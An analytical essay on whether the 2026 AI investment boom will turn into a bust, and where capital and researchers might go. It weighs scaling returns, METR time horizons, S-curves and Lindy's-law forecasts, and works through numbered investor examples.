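# Whether the AI boom will end in a bust, and where its money and researchers would go

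## The AI investment boom and the terms of the debate

In November 2026, shares in chip makers, which supply the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, fell by more than 10% for the second month in a row. The last such run was in 2008 (Ehsan, 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). That month Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, made the biggest stock market debut on record, but its shares lost most of their early gains within a day (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*).

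A long boom led up to both events. Most of the money has gone to a few companies and to one family of methods, large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Some observers think the boom is a bubble, meaning that investors are paying more for assets than the income from those assets will justify. If they are right, a good deal of money and many researchers will eventually have to go elsewhere, and people who follow the industry disagree sharply about where.

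### Who spends the money, and on what

The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that build and run data centres. Their spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and the chips inside them, is called capital expenditure. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the forecasts of those three companies and Meta, which builds on a similar scale, and gets $720–740 billion for 2026. This total includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's spending on warehouses. In the third quarter, the four companies spent 84% more than a year earlier.

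Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, are the hyperscalers' most demanding customers. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their compute, the computing power they use to train and run models, while Google DeepMind gets its compute from its parent company. Chip makers sell the processors, and the most important of them, Nvidia, also invests in AI companies that use its chips.

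The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes the financing of AI as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a supplier funds a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. The Bank worries that trouble in one place now spreads more easily to others. Morningstar's *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) reported that even shares in Caterpillar, which sells power equipment to data centres, fell along with those of chip makers before the market opened on 20 November.

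### What the compute is for

Nearly all of this spending is based on the observation that a language model tends to improve when its developers give it more compute, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). Improving models this way is called scaling. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren (2026) calls scaling the foundation of the whole industry but warns that it is harder than it sounds. Most of the early gains came from pre-training, which adjusts the model's parameters so that it better predicts each next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then train the model further to be useful in conversation. Since about 2024 they have also relied on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching good answers, to make reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models gave the labs another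 way to use compute, because a company can now use more of it on each answer as well as on training.

Scaling is inherently expensive. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines a model's accuracy as the reciprocal of its test loss, which is its error in predicting unseen text. On that definition, accuracy grows as the 1/20th power of compute, so doubling it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. A small fall in prediction error can go with a large gain in what a model can do, so this figure doesn't show that the money is wasted. The power law helps explain why budgets keep multiplying, because each equal proportional gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. A lab that relies on scaling alone can't sustain such gains at a steady pace by adding a fixed sum every year.

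### Three curves that people run together

Arguments about the boom tend to conflate what AI can do, how widely people use it, and how much investors put into it. Investment buys compute, compute improves the models, better models attract users, and users bring in the revenue that is supposed to reward the investors. But a change in one of these doesn't reliably change the next, so it helps to define a bust and a capability slowdown independently of each other. A bust is a sharp and lasting fall in the prices of AI companies and in new investment in them. A capability slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate at which AI systems improve.

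The autumn of 2026 suggests how a bust could come without a capability slowdown. Nvidia's shares lost 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November. AP's *Wall Street ends month on first 2-day winning streak in weeks* (2026) attributes the market's swings to long-standing fears that AI won't earn enough to justify the investment, interest rates that make data centres more expensive to finance, and election results that could bring tighter regulation. Bomey adds a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive. None of these causes involves models improving more slowly, and the Bank of England found that the capabilities of the leading models had kept growing since July, while investors' hopes for AI earnings swung back and forth.

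Calling this a bust would be premature, though. On 2 December the main index of American chip shares was still 35.9% above its end-2025 level, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, finished November about 6% below its peak. The S&P 500 lost 49% when the dot-com bubble burst, according to INET's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*.

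The closest example of the reverse case, a capability slowdown without a bust, is the scare of late 2024. Willison (2024), summarising an essay by Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, wrote that no big lab had produced a convincing leap forward in the two years since OpenAI's GPT-4. The dominant story had become that scaling up models was dead and that using more compute on each answer would replace it. Investors did not leave, and on Fitzgerald's figures the four big spenders will spend roughly three times as much in 2026 as they did in 2024. The example is imperfect because reasoning models soon ended the scare, and the slowdown, if there was one, did not last. It is better evidence of how investors respond to a stall they expect to pass than of how they would respond to a lasting one.

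The number of AI users can also rise while AI companies' share prices fall. Stuart Armstrong's essay *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* argues that AI might transform the economy and still be a bubble, if AI companies fail to collect enough of the value they create. Armstrong thinks they might fail because models that anyone can download trail the best ones by only a few months, perhaps a year. If the leading companies raised their prices too far, a competitor could buy chips, put a pleasant interface on a free model and undercut them.

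Deconcentration can mean spreading money, computing power and researchers over more organisations or over more technical approaches. If twenty new companies all trained large language models, the industry would have more organisations but the same narrow range of methods. One large company that funded a dozen unusual research programmes would widen that range without adding any organisations. A bust could easily bring one kind of deconcentration without the other, so anyone who hopes for it should say which kind they mean.

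### The S-curve

People who expect a capability slowdown usually have an S-curve in mind: growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens towards a ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* uses the example of an epidemic. At first each patient infects others and the total number of cases grows exponentially. Later almost everyone has had the disease, new victims are hard to find, and the total levels off. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

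h(t) = K / (1 + exp(-r(t - t0)))

Here h(t) is the level at time t of whatever is growing. K is the ceiling, which h approaches and never passes. The rate r sets how fast h grows early on, and t0 is the midpoint, when h reaches half of K.

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than the 1 beside it, so h(t) is close to K exp(r(t - t0)), which is exponential growth with a doubling time of ln 2 / r. The proportional growth rate at any moment is r(1 - h/K). It starts near r, falls to r/2 at the midpoint, and then approaches zero.

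Suppose K is 100 and r is 1 per year. Four years before the midpoint the curve is at 1.8, and a year later it is at 4.7, a rise of 164%. In the last year before the midpoint it rises from 27 to 50, or 86%, and in the following year from 50 to 73, or 46%. But those two years bring the largest absolute gains, 23 points each. So two people looking at the same part of the curve can disagree about whether progress is slowing if one measures growth in percentages and the other in points.

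A worse problem is that a higher ceiling and a later midpoint can cancel out in the early part of the curve, where h(t) is close to K exp(r(t - t0)). The ceiling is therefore hard to estimate from early data, which it has barely begun to affect. If K in the example rises from 100 to 1,000 and the midpoint comes 2.3 years later, the new curve is at 1.83 four years before the original midpoint, and the old one is at 1.80. Noisy data couldn't distinguish the two. By the original midpoint, the new curve is at 91 and the old one is at 50.

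### Measuring capability by time horizon

Much of the debate tracks AI capability by time horizon rather than test scores, because scores can't go above 100% and so must level off even if models keep improving. The measure comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

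Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain how METR arrives at the number. METR has a set of 228 software tasks, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. Software engineers attempted them against the clock, typically about four attempts to a task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. (For 29% of the tasks it had no usable timings and fell back on an expert's value.) It then ran each AI model on the tasks repeatedly, without human help, and fitted this equation to the results:

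log(p / (1 - p)) = a - b log2(T)

T is the time a task takes a person, p is the model's chance of completing it, and METR estimates a and b separately for each model. The time horizon is the value of T at which p is one half. The left-hand side is then zero, so T = 2^(a/b).

GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon of the leading models doubled roughly every seven months, which means it more than tripled each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) takes this rate as its starting point. METR kept adding new models to its chart until May 2026, and the growth still looks exponential.

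The measure has limits that matter for any argument about a slowdown. It covers only software work, and someone has to check the work of a model that fails half the time. It may also make some of the earlier growth look more impressive than it was. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI models, so the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. But they don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially, and their correction doesn't support the idea that the later, harder gains were illusory.

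### Four positions

The first position is that a bust would bring deconcentration, because funders and researchers would turn to other approaches if they could no longer count on ever more compute. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, expected researchers to make a similar shift once the growth of compute slowed. Others expect stacked S-curves, in which each new method rises as the previous one flattens, so that the total keeps growing with or without a bust. A third camp thinks that investors will lose their money while everyone else keeps the technology. The economist Brad DeLong, quoting the *Financial Times* blog FT Alphaville, considers this the most likely end of an AI bubble. The last position is that a bust would leave AI in fewer hands, since the survivors would have, in the words of one reply to Armstrong's essay, "their pick of the wreckage".

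Believers in deconcentration and believers in stacked S-curves agree that new methods will come, but disagree about who will pay for them. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that if scaling stalled, the frontier labs would spend a few months trying out ideas they already had and then continue from where they had stopped. If so, outsiders would get little chance to take the lead. The other two camps disagree about who picks up the assets. FT Alphaville imagines the remains of a trillion dollars of investment passing to underfunded labs and factories, whereas the reply to Armstrong imagines a company like Google taking over both the half-finished data centres and the researchers.

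Much of the rest of the debate is about evidence. It isn't settled that there will be a bust. Mathis (2026), in *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?*, describes a possible soft landing in which investors merely become choosier. Whether that calm would be justified depends on whether AI revenue catches up with the spending. Nor is it settled that progress will soon flatten. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) interprets METR's data as a set of S-curves that will level off without new breakthroughs, while others see no sign of levelling off in the same data. The debate also depends on how concentrated AI already is, whether the money and people that left earlier technology booms, or AI itself in its lean decades, went to rival ideas or simply went away, and how much a fall in spending would slow the technology down. In the simple model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under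 Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, provided that AI systems don't start speeding up their own development without extra compute.

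## The case that a bust would spread money and researchers more widely

People who hope that a bust would open AI up to other methods rely on a chain of five claims:

1. Money and talent have bunched around scaled language models.
2. Returns to scaling those models will diminish.
3. Investors will respond by marking down the companies that depend on scaling.
4. The fall will release cheap compute and experienced staff.
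5. Both will go to neglected approaches, and not to other industries or to the giants that survive.

Different people defend different links in this argument, and the conclusion is much less certain than any single link. Someone who gave each of the five links an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, should give the conclusion only a 33% chance.

### Money and talent have bunched around one method

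François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles to test whether AI can handle unfamiliar problems, complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room". He said OpenAI had set back progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) by perhaps five to ten years, because it had caused frontier labs to stop publishing their research and because the excitement it set off drew new resources into language models and away from other work. He estimated that roughly a thousand times fewer people worked on AI in 2015 or 2016, but said the field moved faster then because they explored more directions.

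Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start the lab Safe Superintelligence, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that AI now has "more companies than ideas". He attributes this to pre-training, which he says gave companies a low-risk way to invest. They knew that adding compute and data would produce a better model, but had no such assurance about having researchers look for new ideas.

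Benchmarks, the standard tests by which AI researchers compare their systems, have also narrowed the field, according to *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). Chollet says a benchmark tends to catch on only if existing methods already make some progress on it, so a test that requires new ideas attracts few people. Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued in 2020 that ideas often win because they happen to suit the available hardware. Kahn (2026) describes this "hardware lottery" in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*. Hooker's later paper *On the Slow Death of Scaling* also cites the cost of taking part in AI research. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, quotes her view that the growth of compute "marginalized academia from meaningfully participating in AI progress".

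The hopeful case depends on distinguishing large language models from AI as a whole. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, said in November 2025 that large language models were in a bubble, which might burst in 2026, but that AI as a whole was not. He thought too much money was going into the idea that one huge model would solve everybody's problems, while AI for biology, chemistry, images and sound was only getting started.

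This first link would be false if unconventional research could already find backers, and to some extent it can. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes several well-known researchers who have raised large sums for rival methods during the boom. Results on Chollet's own test, ARC, are also awkward for his argument, because a language model from OpenAI, the company he had blamed for holding the field back, made a large advance on it. OpenAI's GPT models had improved only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. Then in December 2024 its reasoning model o3 scored 87.5% in a version that used a great deal of compute. Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

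### Why investors may try too few methods

Crowding would do harm only if investors had crowded into the wrong approach. Economists have a general reason to expect investors to back too few approaches, because whoever pays to prove a new method rarely keeps all the benefit. Sutskever expects this to happen in AI. He thinks that once one company shows that something different is possible, others will try to work out how it did so and then compete on price.

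Suppose ten investors have one stake each. The leading method has a 60% chance of working, whether nine or ten investors back it. A rival method has a 20% chance of working but earns money only if the leading one fails, so its chance of paying off is 0.4 × 0.2, or 8%. Either method, if it pays off, earns investors 50 in total. If the leading method pays off, its backers share the 50 equally. If the rival pays off with only one backer, that investor keeps 20, and the other nine copy the method and share the remaining 30.

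| | Expected return to each backer of the leading method | Expected return to the lone backer of the rival | Expected return to all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten back the leading method | 3.0 | – | 30 |
| One switches to the rival | 3.6 | 1.6 | 34 |

The group gains 4 if one investor switches, but the investor who switches drops from 3.0 to 1.6, so each would prefer that someone else go first.

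The economist Daron Acemoglu modelled a related problem in *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011). A firm that develops a technology for future use risks having someone improve on it before it comes into use, so firms favour technologies that are profitable now. In Acemoglu's model, researchers with unusual interests partly correct this problem because they pursue their ideas even when other work would be more profitable.

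The example also shows how a bust might help. If p is the leading method's chance of success, an investor expects 5p from staying with it and 4(1 - p) from being the first to switch. Switching is better when p is below 4/9, or about 44%. A general loss of faith in the leading method could therefore lead investors to fund a variety of methods that no investor would have funded alone.

But investors can also leave AI. Suppose a stake would earn 2.5 in some other industry. With p at 60%, the leading method is still the best choice. If p falls to 40%, a stake would earn 2.0 in the leading method, 2.4 in the rival and 2.5 in the other industry, so the first investor to lose faith would leave AI. If the other industry paid only 2.2, the money would go to the rival.

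### Returns to scaling will diminish

Hooker has argued for years against the belief that bigger models are always better. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) treats whether bigger is better as a decades-old dispute at the heart of computer science. *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, which was circulating by January 2026, supports her view with comparisons. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms the older Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. According to Dubach, Hooker found the same pattern across two years of entries to a public leaderboard of open models.

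These comparisons set newer small models against older large ones. They show that training methods improved fast, but a large model built with the newer methods might still be better than a small one. A listener at the talk written up as Hooker (2026), in *Adaption Labs — Gradient-Free Continual Learning*, also pointed out that small models often learn from the outputs of large ones. Hooker accepted that frontier models remain large. She predicted only that frontier labs won't make their pre-trained models another four times bigger under the current architecture. She told Kahn that the reason is "saturation in the architecture".

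Even if Hooker is right, a lab could spend its compute elsewhere. She thinks compute now does more good when a model is answering questions than during pre-training. That shift could weaken the giants even without a bust, because pre-training favours whoever owns one enormous cluster of chips, while the work of answering questions can be spread over many smaller sites.

Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2024), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, also dispute that greater scale is what drives better performance. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tries to measure the decline on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice exam. At the far end of its fitted curve, ten times as much compute adds only one or two percentage points to the score. Each tenfold increase adds a little over a quarter as much as the one before, because the gain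 is proportional to compute raised to the power -0.554. But the fitted curve has a ceiling near 95%, so some of the flattening comes from the exam itself. METR's time horizons, which have no such ceiling, showed no flattening.

Forecasts of how scaling will affect a particular skill are unreliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reanalysed existing data and found that performance on tasks scaled predictably only 39% of the time. When a lab is about to spend billions on a particular skill, neither the lab nor its critics should be confident about whether the money will be wasted.

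Sutskever and Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, think instead that scaling alone is the wrong approach, even if it keeps bringing steady gains. LeCun left Meta to build "world models", systems that learn how the world works largely by observing it. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers language models a dead end. His design compresses what it sees or hears into an abstract summary that leaves out unimportant detail, then makes predictions about that summary rather than predicting each next word. The aim is a machine that can plan by foreseeing the results of its actions. In one demonstration, a robot using a version of the design moved objects it had never seen before.

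Sutskever complains that language models generalise far worse than people do. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, with no one scoring each attempt. Text for pre-training will run out, and reinforcement learning uses a lot of compute to produce rather little learning. He agrees that 100 times more compute would make a difference, but doubts that it would transform everything.

Neither argument implies that the next billion dollars will buy nothing. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. The second link would be false if labs kept finding new ways to turn compute into ability, as they did with reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people when it was released in February 2025. Transformer reported at the time that it seemed to confirm that pre-training was yielding smaller gains, but progress continued.

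Progress could also slow because the money runs out, even if each unit of compute stays as useful as it is now. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't keep compute growing at its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, it would take until around 2050 to repeat this decade's growth in pre-training compute.

### Investors will mark the companies down

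The most serious objection to this argument is that returns can diminish without causing a bust, provided each improvement is worth more than the last.

If an AI agent must get 20 steps right in a row to finish a job, it finishes 15% of jobs when it gets each step right 91% of the time, 36% at 95%, and 67% at 98%. Improving from 91% to 95% adds 21 points to the share of finished jobs, while the smaller improvement from 95% to 98% adds 31. A customer might pay much more for an agent that usually succeeds than for one that usually fails.

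*2026 in LLMs (so far)* (Willison, 2026) describes two models released in November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, as incremental improvements. Yet they made coding agents, which had often made mistakes, "reliable enough to use on a day-to-day basis". A graph of test scores could have shown diminishing returns while coding agents were becoming much more valuable.

So the third link holds only if the extra income from the next model falls short of what the model costs, or at least of what investors have already priced into the shares. A flattening curve alone isn't enough. Competition could cause that shortfall even if the models keep getting more valuable. Sutskever thinks that labs whose progress stalled could still earn "stupendous revenue", but maybe not profits, because they would struggle to differentiate themselves from one another.

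Stuart Armstrong's *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, which dates from around the end of 2025, lists signs that investors were already overpaying. Events have overtaken some of them:

- Armstrong thought that the best models were improving only slowly outside coding. That no longer holds. Transformer credits reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers with much of the recent progress in reasoning and in using computers, as well as in coding.
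- The essay saw no large surge in new products and software. Coding agents became dependable at about the time Armstrong was writing, so their absence from the record up to then says little about what followed.
- Armstrong pointed to missing profits, and never claimed that revenue was flat. One reply noted that in a single year revenue had grown about 3½-fold at OpenAI and 9-fold at Anthropic. That is impressive, but it doesn't answer a point about profits.
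- Some stock market analysts had soured on AI. The autumn of 2026 made this sign stronger.

Armstrong also saw no mass unemployment and no sudden leap in the economy. This is weak evidence because, as noted in the same reply, anything that grows exponentially looks small until shortly before it is large.

The essay is weaker where it draws conclusions about the technology from its finances. Armstrong writes that if language models were a quick path to AGI there would certainly be no bubble, so a bubble would mean that they aren't. But Armstrong also argues that cheap open models could stop the leading companies from profiting even if AI transformed the economy. If so, investors could lose their money on a technology that works extremely well, and a bust would not show that scaling had failed.

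### Cheap compute and experienced staff will become available

A fall in share prices makes compute cheap only if data centres also stand idle or their owners sell them at a loss, and neither will happen if customers keep them busy. The most likely sellers are companies with no other large business to fall back on. The economist Dean Baker singles out Oracle and the "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI computing. Baker reports in *The AI Bubble* (2026) that Oracle's shares had fallen 48.1% in 2026 as of 23 November, and those of CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, 44.8%.

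It is less clear how much cheap compute would help a neglected idea. Sutskever points out that AlexNet, the image-recognition system that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, was built using two graphics chips. No experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used more than 64. If good ideas need so few chips, a shortage of them hasn't been holding those ideas back.

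Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, replied that people accepted the transformer only as researchers tested it with more and more compute. A lab with 50 ideas needs a way to find out which ones will still work at that scale. Patel also cited estimates that companies like OpenAI spend $5–6 billion a year on experiments, while Sutskever's lab had raised $3 billion in total. Sutskever answered that rivals divide their compute among many projects and products, so the gap in research compute is smaller than it looks. Cheap compute would probably matter most at the stage Patel describes, when researchers test whether a small result holds at a larger scale.

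"The Hardware Lottery" by Hooker points to a further difficulty. It argues that a research idea can succeed because it suits the available hardware, rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The chips left over from a language model boom would suit language models, so computing costs would fall most for methods that run well on those chips. A method that needed different hardware would gain much less.

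The same goes for people. By Hooker's estimate, the world has fewer than 5,000 engineers with the skill to run a frontier lab's largest training jobs, and she describes much of what they know as settings passed from one apprentice to the next. These skilled engineers could learn other methods, but their most valuable knowledge is about the crowded one. An employer that still trained large language models would have good reason to outbid a start-up that didn't.

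### Neglected approaches will get them

Baker calls a deflating bubble "a great thing" because a bubble sends money to the wrong places, much as dogmatic central planners might put it into outdated factories. This is a good reason to want the waste to stop, but the freed money could go just as well into housing or medicine as into other kinds of AI. Armstrong expects new ideas and algorithms to keep appearing after a bust, but also tells AI safety researchers to prepare for many of their funders to leave.

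The alternatives aren't all cheap, either. The head of Odyssey, a start-up that builds world models, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are roughly at the stage of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. To improve as language models did, they will need far more data, and video of everyday tasks is harder to collect than text. Some of the new labs have no product and no plans for revenue. They depend on patient investors, so a bust could hurt them before it hurt a large company with profits from other businesses.

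The large AI companies are also interested in these ideas. Google DeepMind is building world models, and OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, to study new architectures. If a neglected approach began to work while start-ups were short of money, a large company could buy the start-up behind it or hire its staff. According to Baker, Hugging Face, whose head wanted the field to look beyond scaled models, now belongs to Nvidia, the largest supplier of chips for those models.

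Much therefore depends on why investors sell. If they sell because interest rates have risen or price competition has wiped out profits, scaling still works, and whoever buys the cheap data centres will want to train more language models. If they sell because scaling has stopped working, researchers have a reason to change methods, but funders may become wary of AI in general. The hopeful outcome requires investors to lose faith in scaled language models but not in AI, the distinction Delangue drew. The selling of November 2026 didn't follow that distinction. It reached even Caterpillar, and market reporters attributed it to causes that had little to do with the limits of language models.

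## The case that new S-curves will keep replacing old ones

People who believe in stacked S-curves expect the frontier labs to keep changing methods themselves. If the labs did, investors could leave their money there and would never have to choose between scaled language models and the rest of AI.

### Earlier handovers

AI's recent history fits this view fairly well. Until about 2022, most of the gains came from larger pre-training runs. A model with only pre-training continues whatever text it receives, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers turned these models into chatbots with instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, and with further training on people's ratings of its answers. Reasoning models followed in 2024. Since then developers have used models as agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, and more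 recently as teams of agents that divide up a job.

It is harder to show that gains from the older methods had flattened when the newer ones came along. Larger pre-training runs seemed to disappoint in late 2024, but the labs may not have released a model with much more pre-training than GPT-4 by then, and outsiders can't easily tell a pause in spending from a limit of the method. The new methods also didn't replace the old ones, since a reasoning model is still a pre-trained language model with more training on top.

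Aviation is a clearer example. A piston-engined plane set a record of 755 km/h in 1939, and by 2017 the fastest piston-engined plane in level flight had reached only 855 km/h, 13% more. But a jet took the overall record in 1945 at 976 km/h, and by 1976 the record was 3,530 km/h. An engineer who studied only piston-engined planes could have predicted their speeds correctly and still badly underestimated how fast planes would become.

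Computing hardware went through more handovers, from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Sichel (2021), in *The Price of Nails since 1695*, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the real cost of computing fell by a factor of at least 2 trillion, or about 41 halvings, between 1850 and the early 2000s.

Brian Potter's book *The Origins of Efficiency* (2025) explains why a single method tends to follow an S-curve. According to a review at Econlib, Potter thinks progress is slow at first because a new technique has many problems. Once people have solved enough of them, one design becomes dominant and attracts many tinkerers, who improve it quickly until they begin to run out of things to improve.

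### Every exponential flattens, but when?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the stacked view in two essays in May 2026. The first, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, grants that every exponential eventually flattens but argues that this doesn't tell us when it will happen. United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, but the rates kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to level off, and it didn't. Alexander's third example is a statistical fit to METR's time horizons that newer models soon exceeded.

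Alexander picked these cases because the forecasters predicted the end too early. One could just as easily collect trends that stopped when people expected them to continue. Still, the examples show that "it must flatten eventually" is a poor reason to expect flattening next year.

Alexander thinks the best way to predict the end of a trend is to understand what produces it. Someone who knows how fast a disease spreads and how many people can catch it can forecast an epidemic. For people who don't understand the process, he recommends defaulting to Lindy's law, by which a process will "on average" last about as long again as it already has.

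### The Lindy calculation

Alexander's numbers come from the same formula that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied to the Berlin Wall. Gott visited the Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and reasoned that because nothing was special about the timing of his visit, it was equally likely to fall at any point in the Wall's life. There was therefore a 50% chance that he had come during the middle half of that life, in which case the Wall would stand for another third to three times its current age, or 2⅔ to 24 more years. It fell 20 years later. The physicist Carlton Caves discusses the argument in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*.

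Now suppose a trend has lasted t years. If an observer is equally likely to find it at any point in its life, the chance that no more than a fraction x of that life has passed is simply x. The trend will last at least s more years if the t years so far are no more than t/(t + s) of the total. So:

P(at least s more years) = t / (t + s)

Alexander dates the scaling of language models from 2019, so the trend is seven years old. The chance that it lasts at least two more years is 7/(7 + 2), or 78%, which leaves a 22% chance that it ends sooner. The median remaining duration equals the trend's current age, so it is another seven years.

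The formula has no finite mean, so "on average" is the wrong phrase here. A few trends last so long that they dominate any average. If we cap each trend's remaining life at 100 years, the mean is 19 years. If we raise the cap to 1,000 years, the mean is 35, and it keeps growing as the cap rises.

Lindy's law gives different odds depending on whether it refers to the mean or the median remaining life. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the law to signals from alien civilisations, shows that a mean remaining life proportional to age requires a distribution in which long lives are rarer. If the mean remaining life equals the present age t, the chance of lasting s more years is the square of t/(t + s). A seven-year-old trend then has a 40% chance of ending within two years, and its median remaining life is only 2.9 years. Elsewhere in the essay Alexander writes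 "median", which gives his 22%.

### How soon the next method might come

In his second essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander replies to people who say that AGI is far off because language models can't get there without a new paradigm. He applies the same formula, but t is now the time since the last discovery of similar importance. He dates the transformer to 2017, nine years before the essay, so the median wait for an equally important discovery is nine more years. He dates modern deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, to 2010, so the median wait for a discovery as important as that is sixteen years.

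Alexander also asks how soon there is a 25% chance of a breakthrough. The chance of no breakthrough by then is 75%, and t/(t + s) equals 3/4 when s is t/3. That gives three years for a successor to the transformer and 5⅓ years, which he rounds to five, for a successor to deep learning.

The formula supports the expectation of a long wait just as well. The chance of still waiting falls to 25% when s is 3t, so the next transformer has a 25% chance of taking more than 27 years, and the next deep learning has the same chance of taking more than 48. Alexander regards his estimates as upper bounds, because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast and AI systems may soon contribute to the research. He may be right, but his argument uses knowledge about the process, and the formula was supposed to work without it. An estimate adjusted for the growing number of researchers should also be adjusted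 for whatever might slow them down.

The essay's most important prediction about a bust is that the labs would get past a stall within a few months, and it doesn't depend on Lindy's law. Alexander thinks the labs have no reason to risk a new paradigm while scaling works, but already have proposals to try if it stops. He points out that the transformer took five years to lead to ChatGPT, but most of that time went into scaling up. Labs that already own the compute could skip much of the wait.

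By his own formula, though, the chance that a discovery as important as the transformer arrives in the next six months is only about 5%. "A few months" is plausible only if somebody has already made the discovery and the labs just need to test it at scale. A smaller step would be easier to find. If the last step of that size was the reasoning model, two years ago, the chance of another in the next six months is 20%.

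If Alexander is right, the labs would have both the compute and the candidate methods for the next S-curve, so investors would have little reason to move their money elsewhere. In a stall, the labs would then try a wider range of methods for a while, but no new organisations would join the field.

### When did the trend start?

The Lindy calculation depends on a starting date, and Alexander admits that 2019 is somewhat arbitrary. Most of the alternatives in this table come from his second essay.

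| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 (years) | Chance of ending within two years | Median further life (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1967, networks with several layers | 59 | 3% | 59 |
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 | 11% | 16 |
| 2017, the transformer | 9 | 18% | 9 |
| 2019, scaling of language models | 7 | 22% | 7 |
| 2022, chatbots | 4 | 33% | 4 |
| 2024, reasoning models | 2 | 50% | 2 |

The rows describe different trends, so the choice between them isn't completely arbitrary. Someone asking whether reinforcement learning will keep making reasoning models better should start in 2024, while someone asking whether AI will keep improving by one means or another should start much earlier. But two people can still follow the rule faithfully and get 3% and 50%, because the estimate depends mostly on what they count as the same trend, and Lindy's law doesn't help them decide that.

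The list of discoveries has a similar problem. It has no entry between 1967 and 2010, and then the gaps shrink to seven, five and two years. Discoveries may be coming faster, or people may remember small recent steps and forget older ones. Backpropagation, which developers use to train nearly all neural networks, became popular in the 1980s but isn't on the list.

### Limits that people already know about

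Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that Gott's reasoning holds only for something whose age the observer doesn't know. Once the age is known, a forecast has to use the observer's prior beliefs about how long such things last. Gott's formula then follows only if the prior probability of a total lifetime T is proportional to 1/T², a prior with no built-in time scale. Caves therefore accepts the formula only where nobody can identify a relevant time scale.

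Dogs have an obvious time scale. In 1999 Caves listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his university department and picked the six over ten years old. Gott's rule gave each of them a 50% chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each dog that it would die before then, at odds of 2:1 in Gott's favour, but Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

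AI is more like the dogs than like a complete mystery. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that compute growth will slow from about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Lindy's law gives a seven-year-old trend a 70% chance of lasting three more years whether or not the money runs out, but if compute drives the trend, the odds should depend on the money. Alexander would probably agree, since he uses the rule mainly to challenge people who predict an early end without offering a model. The rule works well for that, but someone who has a model of chips, data and funding should use the model instead.

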